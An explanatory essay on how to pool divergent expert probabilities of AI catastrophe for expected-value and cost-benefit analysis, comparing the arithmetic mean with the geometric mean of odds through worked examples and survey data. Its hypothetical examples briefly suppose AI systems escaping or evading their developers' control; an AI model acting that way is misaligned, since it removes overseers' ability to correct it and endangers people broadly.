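# Which pooled probability of AI catastrophe belongs in expected-value and cost-benefit analysis

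## How expert probabilities enter a cost-benefit calculation

A pooled probability combines several people's probabilities for the same event into one figure. Analysts use pooled probabilities when there are no past cases to count, as with an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control away from it. Experts' estimates of how likely this is differ by factors of hundreds, sometimes more. Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to weigh what a policy costs against the value of the harm it prevents, usually takes only one probability as an input. A planner deciding how much to spend on AI safety, or whether to regulate or pause AI development, therefore has to combine the estimates into one or find a way to decide without a single probability.

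The probability enters through the expected loss, which is the probability of an event times the loss if it happens. A 1% chance of losing 500 dollars is an expected loss of 5 dollars. Where the loss is human life, governments use the value of a statistical life, the sum at which they price small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they pay 10 million dollars, and on average one of them lives who would otherwise have died. Ten million dollars is roughly the figure that United States agencies use. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies it to AI in one line:

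1% × 10 million dollars = 100,000 dollars a person

That is more than the country's yearly output per person, about 85,000 dollars. But the payment covers the rest of a person's life, so Jones spreads it out. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, the payment would be perhaps 5–10% of income a year, before adjusting for how much of the risk the money removes. The multiplication also becomes less reliable as the risk grows, because economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid small risks, and nobody can pay twenty times their wealth to avoid a large one.

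The 10 million dollars is a convention with some official standing, while the 1% is a judgement. Jones calls the 1% a reasonable benchmark and treats it as conservative. He also cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and whose averages were above 10%. At 5%, the same calculation gives 500,000 dollars a person.

### Three ways to combine five forecasts

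From here on, the running example is a planner with five hypothetical forecasts of the same catastrophe over the same period: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number. Here the sum is 26.11%, so the mean is 5.2%. A planner can give larger weights to the forecasters they trust more. The median is the middle value when the forecasts are ranked by size, which here is 1%.

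To pool forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, the planner first converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 20%, for example, becomes odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25 (one to four). The planner then takes the logarithm of each forecast's odds, averages these log-odds and converts the average back to a probability.

| Forecast | Odds | Log-odds (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
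| 0.01% | 0.00010 | −9.210 |
| 0.1% | 0.00100 | −6.907 |
| 1% | 0.01010 | −4.595 |
| 5% | 0.05263 | −2.944 |
| 20% | 0.25000 | −1.386 |

The five log-odds average −5.009, which corresponds to odds of 0.00668. Dividing these odds by 1.00668 gives a pooled probability of 0.66%. The method is called the "geometric mean" because multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives the same pooled odds.

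The difference between forecasts of 0.01% and 0.1% is a hundredth of the difference between 1% and 10%, but the two differences are nearly equal in log-odds because each is roughly a tenfold increase. The arithmetic mean therefore depends mostly on the highest forecasts, while the geometric mean of odds, which averages log-odds, gives a very low forecast as much influence as a very high one.

If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the expected loss per person is about $520,000 using the arithmetic mean, $100,000 using the median and $66,000 using the geometric mean of odds. All three rules pool the same five experts' probabilities, but the largest loss is nearly eight times the smallest.

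If the most optimistic forecaster changes their estimate from 0.01% to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean falls by about 0.002 percentage points and still rounds to 5.2%, and the median stays at 1%. But the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.07%. That forecaster's odds have dropped by a factor of 100,000, so the pooled odds drop by the fifth root of 100,000, which is 10. The expected loss under this rule is then less than $7,000 a person. A forecast of exactly zero would make the pooled probability zero, whatever the other four forecasts were.

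The arithmetic mean, by contrast, is more sensitive to changes in the highest forecast. If the lowest forecast is returned to 0.01% and the most pessimistic forecaster moves from 20% to 40%, the arithmetic mean rises to 9.2%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only from 0.66% to 0.81%. Much of the dispute over pooling is about how much an extreme forecast should move the result, which depends on whether the forecaster knows something the others do not or is merely overconfident.

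The choice of pooling rule matters only when the forecasts spread over several orders of magnitude. For forecasts of 4%, 5% and 6%, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 4.94%, a difference too small to change any policy.

### How far real estimates spread

Published estimates do spread that widely, though part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. The largest regular source is a survey of researchers who publish at top AI venues, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run several times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances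 cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the arithmetic mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

In the 2023 round, the gap between median and mean was wider. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Using the mean instead of the median more than triples the probability a planner starts with. The question has no end date, so a respondent could have been thinking of the next decade or the next several centuries.

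The Forecasting Research Institute does set dates. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts gathered between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It did so under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

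An older set of figures comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by what became the Forecasting Research Institute. Over 200 people made forecasts over four months. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and some were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions. An informal forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, lists the results, where extinction means a human population below 5,000. The figures in this table are group medians.

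| Group | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts 2026, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe, over 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts 2026, rapid AI progress | AI catastrophe, over 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters 2022 | AI catastrophe, over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT domain experts 2022 | AI catastrophe, over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
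| XPT superforecasters 2022 | Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| XPT domain experts 2022 | Extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The disagreement is larger over shorter horizons. The 2022 domain experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability about 8 times as high as the superforecasters did, but the ratio was about 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. Even the gap for 2100 makes a large difference to the expected loss. The forum post multiplies the superforecasters' 0.38% by the projected world population and gets 39 million expected deaths. Its author had not checked the workings, but the figure matches a population of a little over 10 billion. Using the domain experts' 3% instead gives about 310 million.

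The LEAP figures are also difficult to use because each is conditional on a stated pace of AI progress. A planner must first decide how likely each pace is. For 2050 and 2100, the median expert's probability is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and for 2030 it is more than twelve times as high.

Medians also don't show the most extreme estimates, some of which are public. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. That is more than 300 times the superforecasters' 2022 median for much the same event by 2050. Four years of rapid AI progress between the two estimates may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,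 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives two more figures, from video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at no less than 10%, a number he finds absurdly high. The article gives no time frame for either figure.

Palisade Research acknowledges that these individuals are not a random sample, since it approached people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented. The large surveys have weaknesses too. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names. *Views on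 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked an adapted version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, gave a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 2023 mean. So the choice of whom to ask can change the pooled probability as much as the choice of pooling rule, and no rule can correct for this unless the planner also decides how much weight each group deserves.

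The word "catastrophe" needs the same care, because some studies use it for far smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, run in three rounds in late 2025, that defined a catastrophic outcome as something like more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial loss between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a probability above 10% of such an outcome, assuming business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its 2026 panel about a milder event, at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage from AI by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Neither number belongs in a calculation where the loss is the death of everyone alive. The probability and the loss must refer to the same event over the same years, and an average of forecasts that differ on either point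 is not the probability of any particular event.

Once the planner has matched the events and dates, the experts still disagree, and writers on the subject propose four ways of handling this. Some use the arithmetic mean because expected loss is proportional to the probability. Others average the log-odds, partly because the resulting geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion, and partly because of how the method has performed on past forecasting questions. A third group would have the planner calculate the costs and benefits under each expert's estimate and then combine the results. A fourth distrusts any single figure and would have the planner either add a margin of caution because the experts disagree or decide without a pooled probability.

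## The case for the arithmetic mean of probabilities

The simplest way to handle five conflicting forecasts is to assume that one forecaster is right, without knowing which. Under this assumption, called the mixture reading, a planner calculates the expected loss from each forecaster's probability and averages the results, weighting each by the chance that its forecaster is right. If the mixture reading holds, the arithmetic mean with these weights is exactly the right pooled probability.

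### The derivation and what it assumes

Call expert i's probability pᵢ, the planner's weight on that expert wᵢ, and the loss from the catastrophe L. The weights add up to 1. If expert 1 is right, the expected loss is p₁ × L, and likewise for the others. The planner does not know who is right, so the overall expected loss is the weighted average of these separate figures:

expected loss = w₁p₁L + w₂p₂L + … + wₙpₙL

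Every term contains the same L, so it comes out as a common factor:

expected loss = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) × L

The term in brackets is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The calculation below uses the five forecasts from the running example, equal weights, and a value of a statistical life of $10 million.

| Forecast | Expected loss per person if this forecaster is right | Contribution at a weight of one fifth |
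|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $200 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 20% | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |

The contributions add up to $522,200, which is 5.222% of $10 million. The 20% forecast contributes more than three quarters of the total, and the two lowest forecasts together contribute less than half of one percent.

The case for the arithmetic mean depends on the mixture reading, because a planner can multiply L by any pooled probability, including one from the geometric mean of odds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) states the general condition that averaging is correct when each number is the probability under one of several alternative cases, only one of which applies. Its example is an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80%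 chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts, and the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. The paper also reports simulating the set-up at least 100,000 times for each of five pairs of numbers, and the observed frequencies matched the average.

With experts it is less obvious what the "cases" are, since nobody can look up the true probability of a one-off catastrophe and see which expert was right. Alex Mennen's forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* offers an interpretation in which one expert gives well-calibrated probabilities that use all the available information (events this expert gives 5% happen about 5% of the time). The other experts' numbers add nothing useful, and the planner cannot tell which expert is the well-informed one, even after seeing every estimate. Real panels rarely fit this description, because most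 experts know something that the others do not. Mennen accepts that a planner who knows where the numbers come from may be able to do better, and defends the arithmetic mean as the best quick rule for one who does not.

Any average of forecasts needs a shared event and shared dates. The derivation also requires the loss, L, to be the same whichever forecaster is right. Suppose the forecaster at 20% expects a catastrophe that kills everyone, while the forecaster at 0.01% expects one that kills a tenth of the population. Then L differs from term to term, and the planner cannot factor it out. The derivation also fails when the quantity at stake is not proportional to the probability, as when a planner converts an annual risk into an expected lifespan.

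### Choosing and changing the weights

Equal weighting is one choice among many. If the planner gives the forecaster at 20% a weight of 5% and splits the rest equally among the other four, the mean falls from 5.2% to 2.45%, and the expected loss falls by more than half. The weights have to reflect how much the planner trusts each forecaster after seeing the forecasts, because an extreme forecast may be a reason to trust its author more or less.

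The weights also have to change as events unfold. *Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 survey of the field by the philosophers Elkin and Pettigrew, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won a race the day before. One thinks it very likely and the other very unlikely, and then they read in the newspaper that she won. A planner who had trusted them equally should now give the first more weight, because that person has the better record. By a theorem of the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they had given to what happened.

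Two hypothetical AI forecasters have equal weights. One gives a 60% chance of a serious incident within two years, and the other gives 20%. If the incident happens, the weights become 75% and 25%. If the first forecaster's probability of catastrophe is then 25% and the second's is 1.5%, the arithmetic mean is 19.1% with the new weights and 13.3% with equal weights. A planner who pooled all their forecasts beforehand and then learned of the incident would also get 19.1%. A planner who averages a new survey every year with equal weights ignores what the incident showed about the forecasters' relative accuracy.

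### Ord's choice between 10 and 500

The philosopher Toby Ord has defended the arithmetic mean with a choice between a certain payoff of 10 and a payoff of 500 with probability p. The gamble has the higher expected value whenever p is above 2%. Two experts estimate p, one at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 5.05%, which gives the gamble an expected value of 25.25 and makes it the better choice. If the estimates are pooled with the geometric mean of odds instead, p is about 1% and the gamble is worth about 5, so the certain 10 is better. The same numbers describe a safety measure that costs 10 and removes a risk of losing 500.

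If the first expert is right, the gamble is worth 50, and a planner who takes the sure 10 forgoes 40. If the second is right, the gamble is worth 0.5, and a planner who takes it forgoes 9.5. If both are equally likely to be right, the gamble is better by 15.25 on average. The planner would have to be more than about 80% confident in the second expert for the sure 10 to be the better choice.

Ord then lowers the second estimate to 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, so the gamble is still worth 25. The geometric mean of odds drops to about 0.001%, which makes the gamble worth about 0.005. Even raising the prize a thousandfold, to 500,000, would not make the gamble worth taking, because its expected value would still be only a little over 5. If the second expert's estimate is exactly zero, no prize is large enough, whatever the first expert thinks. Ord finds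 this crazy, since a one-in-two chance that the 10% is right should be enough to make a prize of 500,000 worth pursuing.

Critics answered that no competent forecaster would say one in a billion about a question on which another competent forecaster says 10%, unless the first had decisive evidence. If that person would also bet heavily at those odds, they argued, the planner ought to listen. Ord replied that scientific experts often do report such numbers. They calculate a figure such as one in a trillion from a model and pass it on without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. He granted that a selected group of practised forecasters might deserve more trust, but considered such groups a special case. For AI catastrophe his reply has some force, because few of the people whose estimates circulate have a scored record on questions with very small probabilities, and they face no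 penalty for giving a probability ten times lower.

Ord suspected that people preferred the geometric mean of odds because it scores well on forecasting questions, and that a good score is not the goal of a planner weighing costs and benefits. But it seems right that a planner's best estimate of a probability should not depend on how they will use it. If they want to be cautious, they can add the caution openly afterwards. Ord's example therefore cannot settle the matter alone. Someone who thinks 1% is the best estimate of p after hearing both experts should take the sure 10. The example shows how much a planner loses by using the geometric mean of odds when the mixture reading is true.

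### Probabilities that must add up

Mennen has an argument that does not rely on the mixture reading. Suppose that exactly one of three things, A, B and C, will happen, and that three experts give these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

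Nothing in the table favours one outcome over another, so any sensible rule should give each a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. It also gives "A or B" 67.5% when the planner pools that as a single question, although A and B pooled separately add up to 65%, so the planner has two different probabilities for the same event. The arithmetic mean avoids both problems. If each expert's probabilities add up, their averages do too, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

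A reader of the post proposed pooling the probabilities for each outcome separately, then scaling the results to total 100%, since they have to add up to 1 only because the planner knows that the outcomes exclude each other and cover every possibility. In the table this gives 33.3% each. Mennen answered that the pooled probability of A then depends on which other questions the planner asked. It is 32.5% if the planner asks the experts only about A, and 33.3% if the planner also asks about B and C. A planner who knows in advance that asking about B and C will raise the probability of A should already be using the higher figure.

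The gap can be much larger than 0.8 points when experts agree on a total but disagree on its parts. For example, two hypothetical experts might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One assigns 9% to AI systems escaping human control and 1% to people misusing them, while the other assigns the reverse.

Suppose two forecasters each put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, but one splits it 9% and 1% between two causes and the other splits it 1% and 9%. If the planner asks only about catastrophe, every pooling rule returns 10%. If the planner asks about the two causes separately, the geometric mean is 3% for each cause and 90% for no catastrophe. Rescaling these to total 100% gives the two causes a combined probability of 6.25%. At $10 million a life, the planner's wording has cut the expected loss per person from $1,000,000 to $625,000. The arithmetic mean gives 5% for each cause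 and 10% in total.

When the planner scales up geometric means, splitting catastrophe into more kinds always lowers its pooled probability, unless the experts agree on the proportions, in which case it stays the same. Splitting "no catastrophe" into more kinds raises the pooled probability of catastrophe, with the same exception. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example from weather forecasting in which two people agree that the chance of no rain is 50% but disagree about whether rain would be heavy or light. Pooling over the three outcomes raises the chance of no rain to about 51.5% (which Elkin and Pettigrew round to 0.52).

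The arithmetic mean has a property that Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), calls eventwise independence, meaning that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts gave that outcome. In one of the thesis's examples, one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The scaled geometric mean for the first outcome is 75%, equal to the higher estimate. If the planner had asked only whether the first outcome would happen, the geometric mean of odds would have been 68%. The arithmetic mean is 67.5% either way. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that weighted arithmetic means are the only pooling rules that satisfy eventwise independence and match the experts whenever they all agree.

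With the geometric mean of odds, pooling the risk in each period separately and adding the results will usually give a different total from pooling the figure for 2100. This problem doesn't arise for a planner with one fixed yes-or-no question, but AI risk seldom comes as one question. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about 2030, 2050 and 2100, and a planner may want the risk in each period to compare policies that take effect at different times.

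### How far one forecaster can move the result

Mennen's other main argument is that one unreliable source can't move the arithmetic mean of many probabilities far. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so one source in an equally weighted panel of a hundred can move the mean by at most one percentage point. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so one source can move their average by any amount.

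He adds that probabilities, not log-odds, are the right scale for decisions. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%. If the first expert moves to 3%, the expected loss implied by their estimate rises by $200,000 a person. If the second moves to one in a billion, the expected loss implied by their estimate falls by about $1,000. Yet the geometric mean of odds changes by a far larger factor in the second case. It rises from 0.10% to 0.18% after the first expert's change, and falls from 0.10% to 0.0003% after the second's.

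Mennen uses a coin example to dispute the usual argument for log-odds, which is that an extreme probability deserves this influence because nobody reaches one without strong evidence. Two experts forecast the next 20 flips. The first gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The second gives 10% to one particular sequence. The first expert has the extreme probability for that sequence but claims no special knowledge of the coin, while the second claims to know a great deal about it. Similarly, someone who puts AI extinction at one in a million may have a detailed reason, or may be starting from the thought that the world does not usually end, and a planner cannot tell which from the number alone.

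But the arithmetic mean protects less well against overconfident pessimists than against overconfident optimists. A shift of a few percentage points is small on a scale from 0 to 100% but enormous when the other forecasts are below 1%. In the running example, the forecaster at 20% keeps the mean at or above 4%, a fifth of 20%. Even if the other four all said one in a billion, the expected loss would still be $400,000 a person. So an overconfident pessimist can move the arithmetic mean roughly as much as an overconfident optimist can move the geometric mean of odds, except that the pessimist's influence has a ceiling.

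### When one wild estimate sets the answer

A comment under Mennen's post illustrates this with a lottery. Nine people out of ten say that a ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%. If the prize is $10 million and a ticket costs $2, a planner using this mean calculates an expected prize of $100,000 per ticket and buys as many as possible. Suppose the nine are right, so a ticket is worth only 10 cents. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million, which values a ticket at 50 cents, so a planner using it would correctly decide not to buy.

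Another commenter on the post agreed that a planner should not average here. When the true probability is fairly well known and a few people are completely wrong, this commenter would use something like a trimmed median, which excludes the extreme answers. On the mixture reading, the mistake is giving a weight of one tenth to a person who plainly does not understand lotteries. The ticket is a bad buy only if the planner puts the chance that this person is right below about two in a million. For a lottery, such a low probability is easy to justify because anybody can count the combinations.

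The same commenter then described a case with the same numbers in which the dissenter is right. The question is whether you will catch, within a year, a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people work out from the sequence's length how rarely it would turn up by chance, and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The arithmetic mean, 1%, is too low by a factor of ten, and the geometric mean of odds is too low by a factor of about two million.

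A planner can't tell the two cases apart from the ten numbers alone and has to know something about how the forecasters reached them. AI catastrophe falls somewhere between the two cases. Counting combinations shows that the tenth lottery player is wrong, but no such calculation shows that the forecaster at 20% is wrong, and no database shows that they are right. A planner who gives that forecaster a weight of only 1% still has to count an expected loss of $20,000 a person from that forecast alone, and a weight of one in a million seems hard to justify. However, this reasoning gives more influence to anyone willing to state a high number. Trimming isn't neutral either, because dropping the highest and lowest of the five forecasts removes the one responsible for most of the expected loss and lowers the arithmetic mean from 5.2% to 2.0%.

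### When the answer lies outside the range of the estimates

The arithmetic mean always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. Mennen himself gives an example. Two experts start from a 50% chance that something is true. Each then finds separate evidence that points against it three to one and ends up at 25%. Someone who has both pieces of evidence should multiply the two ratios, which gives nine to one against, or 10%. If the experts had started from 10% and both moved up to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25% in both cases.

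Tammet and colleagues give the general formula for combining the probabilities of two well-calibrated experts who have independent evidence and the same starting probability, π. The planner multiplies the experts' odds together and then by (1 − π)/π, so that the starting probability counts only once. If both experts start from 50% and reach 80%, the pooled probability should be 94%.

Ord reached a similar conclusion from an example with three playing cards. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says privately that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this if they held the king, so the third player must have it, and the two estimates of 50% combine to 100%. Ord took this to show that no rule that uses only a list of estimates can be right in general, and that the planner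 also needs to know how the experts' information overlaps.

The geometric mean of odds also fails all of these tests, since for a yes-or-no question it too stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. Independent evidence is therefore no reason to prefer it to the arithmetic mean, but it is a reason to ask, before averaging, whether the experts represent rival models or hold different pieces of evidence.

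For AI catastrophe, the formula is difficult to apply even if the planner knows the answer to that question, because there is no agreed starting probability for an event that has never happened. Suppose that two experts both say 5% and that their evidence is independent. If they started from 1%, the combined probability is 21.5%. If they started from 10%, it is 2.4%. At $10 million a life, the expected loss per person is about $2.15 million in the first case and $240,000 in the second.

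## The case for pooling in log-odds

Defenders of the log-odds pool want to estimate the probability the planner should give the event after hearing every expert's report. Statisticians write this as P(event | p₁, …, pₙ), where p₁ is the first expert's probability, p₂ the second's, and so on. Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, grants that nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would take a model of how each expert arrived at their number and how much their information overlaps. He recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default approximation and thinks it is usually the best simple one, partly because it has scored well on past forecasting questions.

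### One probability for every use

If the planner wants the best estimate of the probability given the reports, that estimate can't depend on what the planner will do with it. Sevilla rejects using different pooling methods for different purposes. Ord had suggested that the arithmetic mean suits expected-value calculations even if the geometric mean of odds gets better forecasting scores, and a commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* proposed the arithmetic mean for bets and log-odds for forecasts.

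In the running example, the arithmetic mean is 5.2% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.66%. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the event happens. A planner who bets on the 5.2% values the contract at $5.22 and would buy it for $4. If the same planner also bets on the 0.66%, they value the contract at 66 cents and would sell it for $2. Making both trades loses $2 whether or not the event happens.

Mennen, who prefers the arithmetic mean, agrees with Sevilla that a good forecast and a fair betting price are the same number, though they disagree about what that number is. They are the same because a proper scoring rule, the kind forecasting contests normally use, gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe.

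Sevilla likewise thinks a planner can add caution whichever rule produced the estimate. Ord replied that a single number also discards the spread of the estimates, which a planner may need. Sevilla admitted that he would be more nervous when forecasters disagree widely, because new information could then move the estimate further. On his account, the spread matters to a planner who can wait or pay for research, but one who can do neither should settle on one probability and act on it.

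### Evidence adds up in log-odds

Log-odds are a natural scale for evidence because they turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Under Bayes' rule, an expert revises a probability by multiplying their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. An expert at 1% has log-odds of −4.595. Evidence of four to one adds the natural log of 4, or 1.386, which takes the expert to −3.209, or 3.9%. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, if the experts share a starting probability, the log-odds pool is what a hypothetical expert would believe after receiving evidence of average strength.

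The main theoretical argument for the log-odds pool is external Bayesianity, a property that *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits to the statistician Albert Madansky. A pooling rule has this property if pooling the experts' probabilities and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating each expert's probability first and then pooling.

Suppose expert A puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% and expert B puts it at 1%. Both think that a serious incident, in which an AI system evades its developers' control, has an 80% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if not, so the likelihood ratio is four. The incident then happens.

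| | Expert A | Expert B | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 20% | 1% | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| Planner pools, then updates the pooled figure | | | 16.7% | 31.9% |
| Experts update, then planner pools | 50% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 26.9% |

The incident multiplies A's odds by four, from 1/4 to 1, and B's from 1/99 to 4/99. This raises the geometric mean of their odds from 0.0503 to 0.201, which is also a fourfold increase, because the square root of 4 × 4 is 4. Pooling before or after the update therefore gives the same result.

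With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether the planner updates last year's average or surveys the experts again after the incident. Last year's average of 10.5% corresponds to odds of 0.117, which the incident raises to 0.469, or a probability of 31.9%. Averaging the experts' new answers gives 26.9%. At $10 million a life, the gap is worth about $500,000 a person.

Few other pooling rules are externally Bayesian. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), a rule that calculates each outcome's pooled probability from the experts' probabilities for that outcome has this property only if it is a log-odds pool (or its equivalent for several outcomes) whose weights add up to 1. *Combining Evidence* (2022) adds that an arithmetic mean has it only when one expert has all the weight.

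### Whether the weights should move

The table keeps the experts' weights equal throughout, but a defender of the arithmetic mean would change them after the incident. By Raiffa's theorem, each expert's new weight should be proportional to the probability that expert had given to the incident, which was 32% for A (20% × 80% plus 80% × 20%) and 20.6% for B. A then gets a weight of 61% and B gets 39%, and the weighted mean of their new estimates is 31.9%, the same figure the planner gets by pooling first. *Combining Evidence* proves that updating an arithmetic mean always gives an arithmetic mean of the experts' updated probabilities, with different weights.

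Mennen therefore considers external Bayesianity a defect in any rule that always treats experts equally. But if a planner changes the weights in a log-odds pool to reflect the incident, the pool is no longer externally Bayesian. With weights of 61% and 39%, the log-odds pool after the incident is 22.2% instead of 16.7%.

Sevilla agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but he doubted that the planner gets any such evidence when pooling. Mennen replied that the event itself provides it. Mennen is right when the experts hold rival theories, since the planner is then learning which theory to believe. It is less clear that he is right when they don't. A and B, for example, agreed completely on how to interpret the incident, and A found it less surprising only because A had started with a higher probability of catastrophe.

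The dispute matters less in practice than in theory, because Sevilla also recommends weighting forecasters by their track record. Track records change with events, and external Bayesianity holds only while the weights stay fixed. Planners who pool in log-odds and weight by track record will therefore lose the property whenever they revise the weights.

### Why the causes need not add up

Mennen's other complaint was that the log-odds pool gives probabilities for separate outcomes that don't add up. Its defenders reply that no pooling rule can meet every reasonable requirement. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula is both externally Bayesian and consistent when outcomes are merged. It also cites statisticians who thought both requirements were misguided, because a pooled probability is not anyone's belief and need not behave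 like one.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, question the adding-up requirement. They see no reason why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on its members' probabilities for that combination, when their separate views on snow and on wind carry more information. This objection seems fair for unrelated events like these. It is weaker for the two experts who agreed on a 10% chance of catastrophe and differed only over its cause, because pooling their probabilities for each cause in log-odds gives a total below the 10% they agreed on.

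### Evidence that only some experts have

External Bayesianity covers only evidence that all the experts see and interpret the same way. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that the argument doesn't apply when the sources have different data. Dietrich and List have a separate requirement for that case, individualwise Bayesianity. When only one expert receives the evidence, pooling before updating must give the same result as updating before pooling.

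The log-odds pool fails this test. Suppose expert A works at an AI company and is the only one to learn of the incident, so A moves from 20% to 50% and B stays at 1%. The geometric mean of odds is then 9.1%, but a planner who learned of the incident directly and updated the original 4.8% would reach 16.7%. Pooling has reduced the evidence's likelihood ratio from 4 to its square root, 2. In a panel of five, the same private evidence would have a ratio of only 1.3. The arithmetic mean also fails, since it gives 25.5%, while a planner who updated the original arithmetic mean would reach 31.9%.

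Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling when the experts share their information and multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities instead of averaging them, when each holds private information. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth, because they judge a rule by how well it incorporates evidence. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the mixture reading, on which the arithmetic mean is the correct probability.

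Adding people's evidence keeps more of it than averaging does, but Pettigrew and Weisberg argue in *Geometric Pooling* that adding goes wrong when people pool more than once. In their example, two people each toss the same coin twice in private and pool after each toss. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails both times. If they add their evidence each time, the second round counts the first tosses again, so they reason as if they had seen two heads in six tosses instead of one head in four. Averaging gives the correct proportion of heads, one in four, but treats the sample as half its real size.

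AI researchers have read one another's arguments and estimates for years, so adding up their evidence would count much of it several times. The log-odds pool looks safer in this respect.

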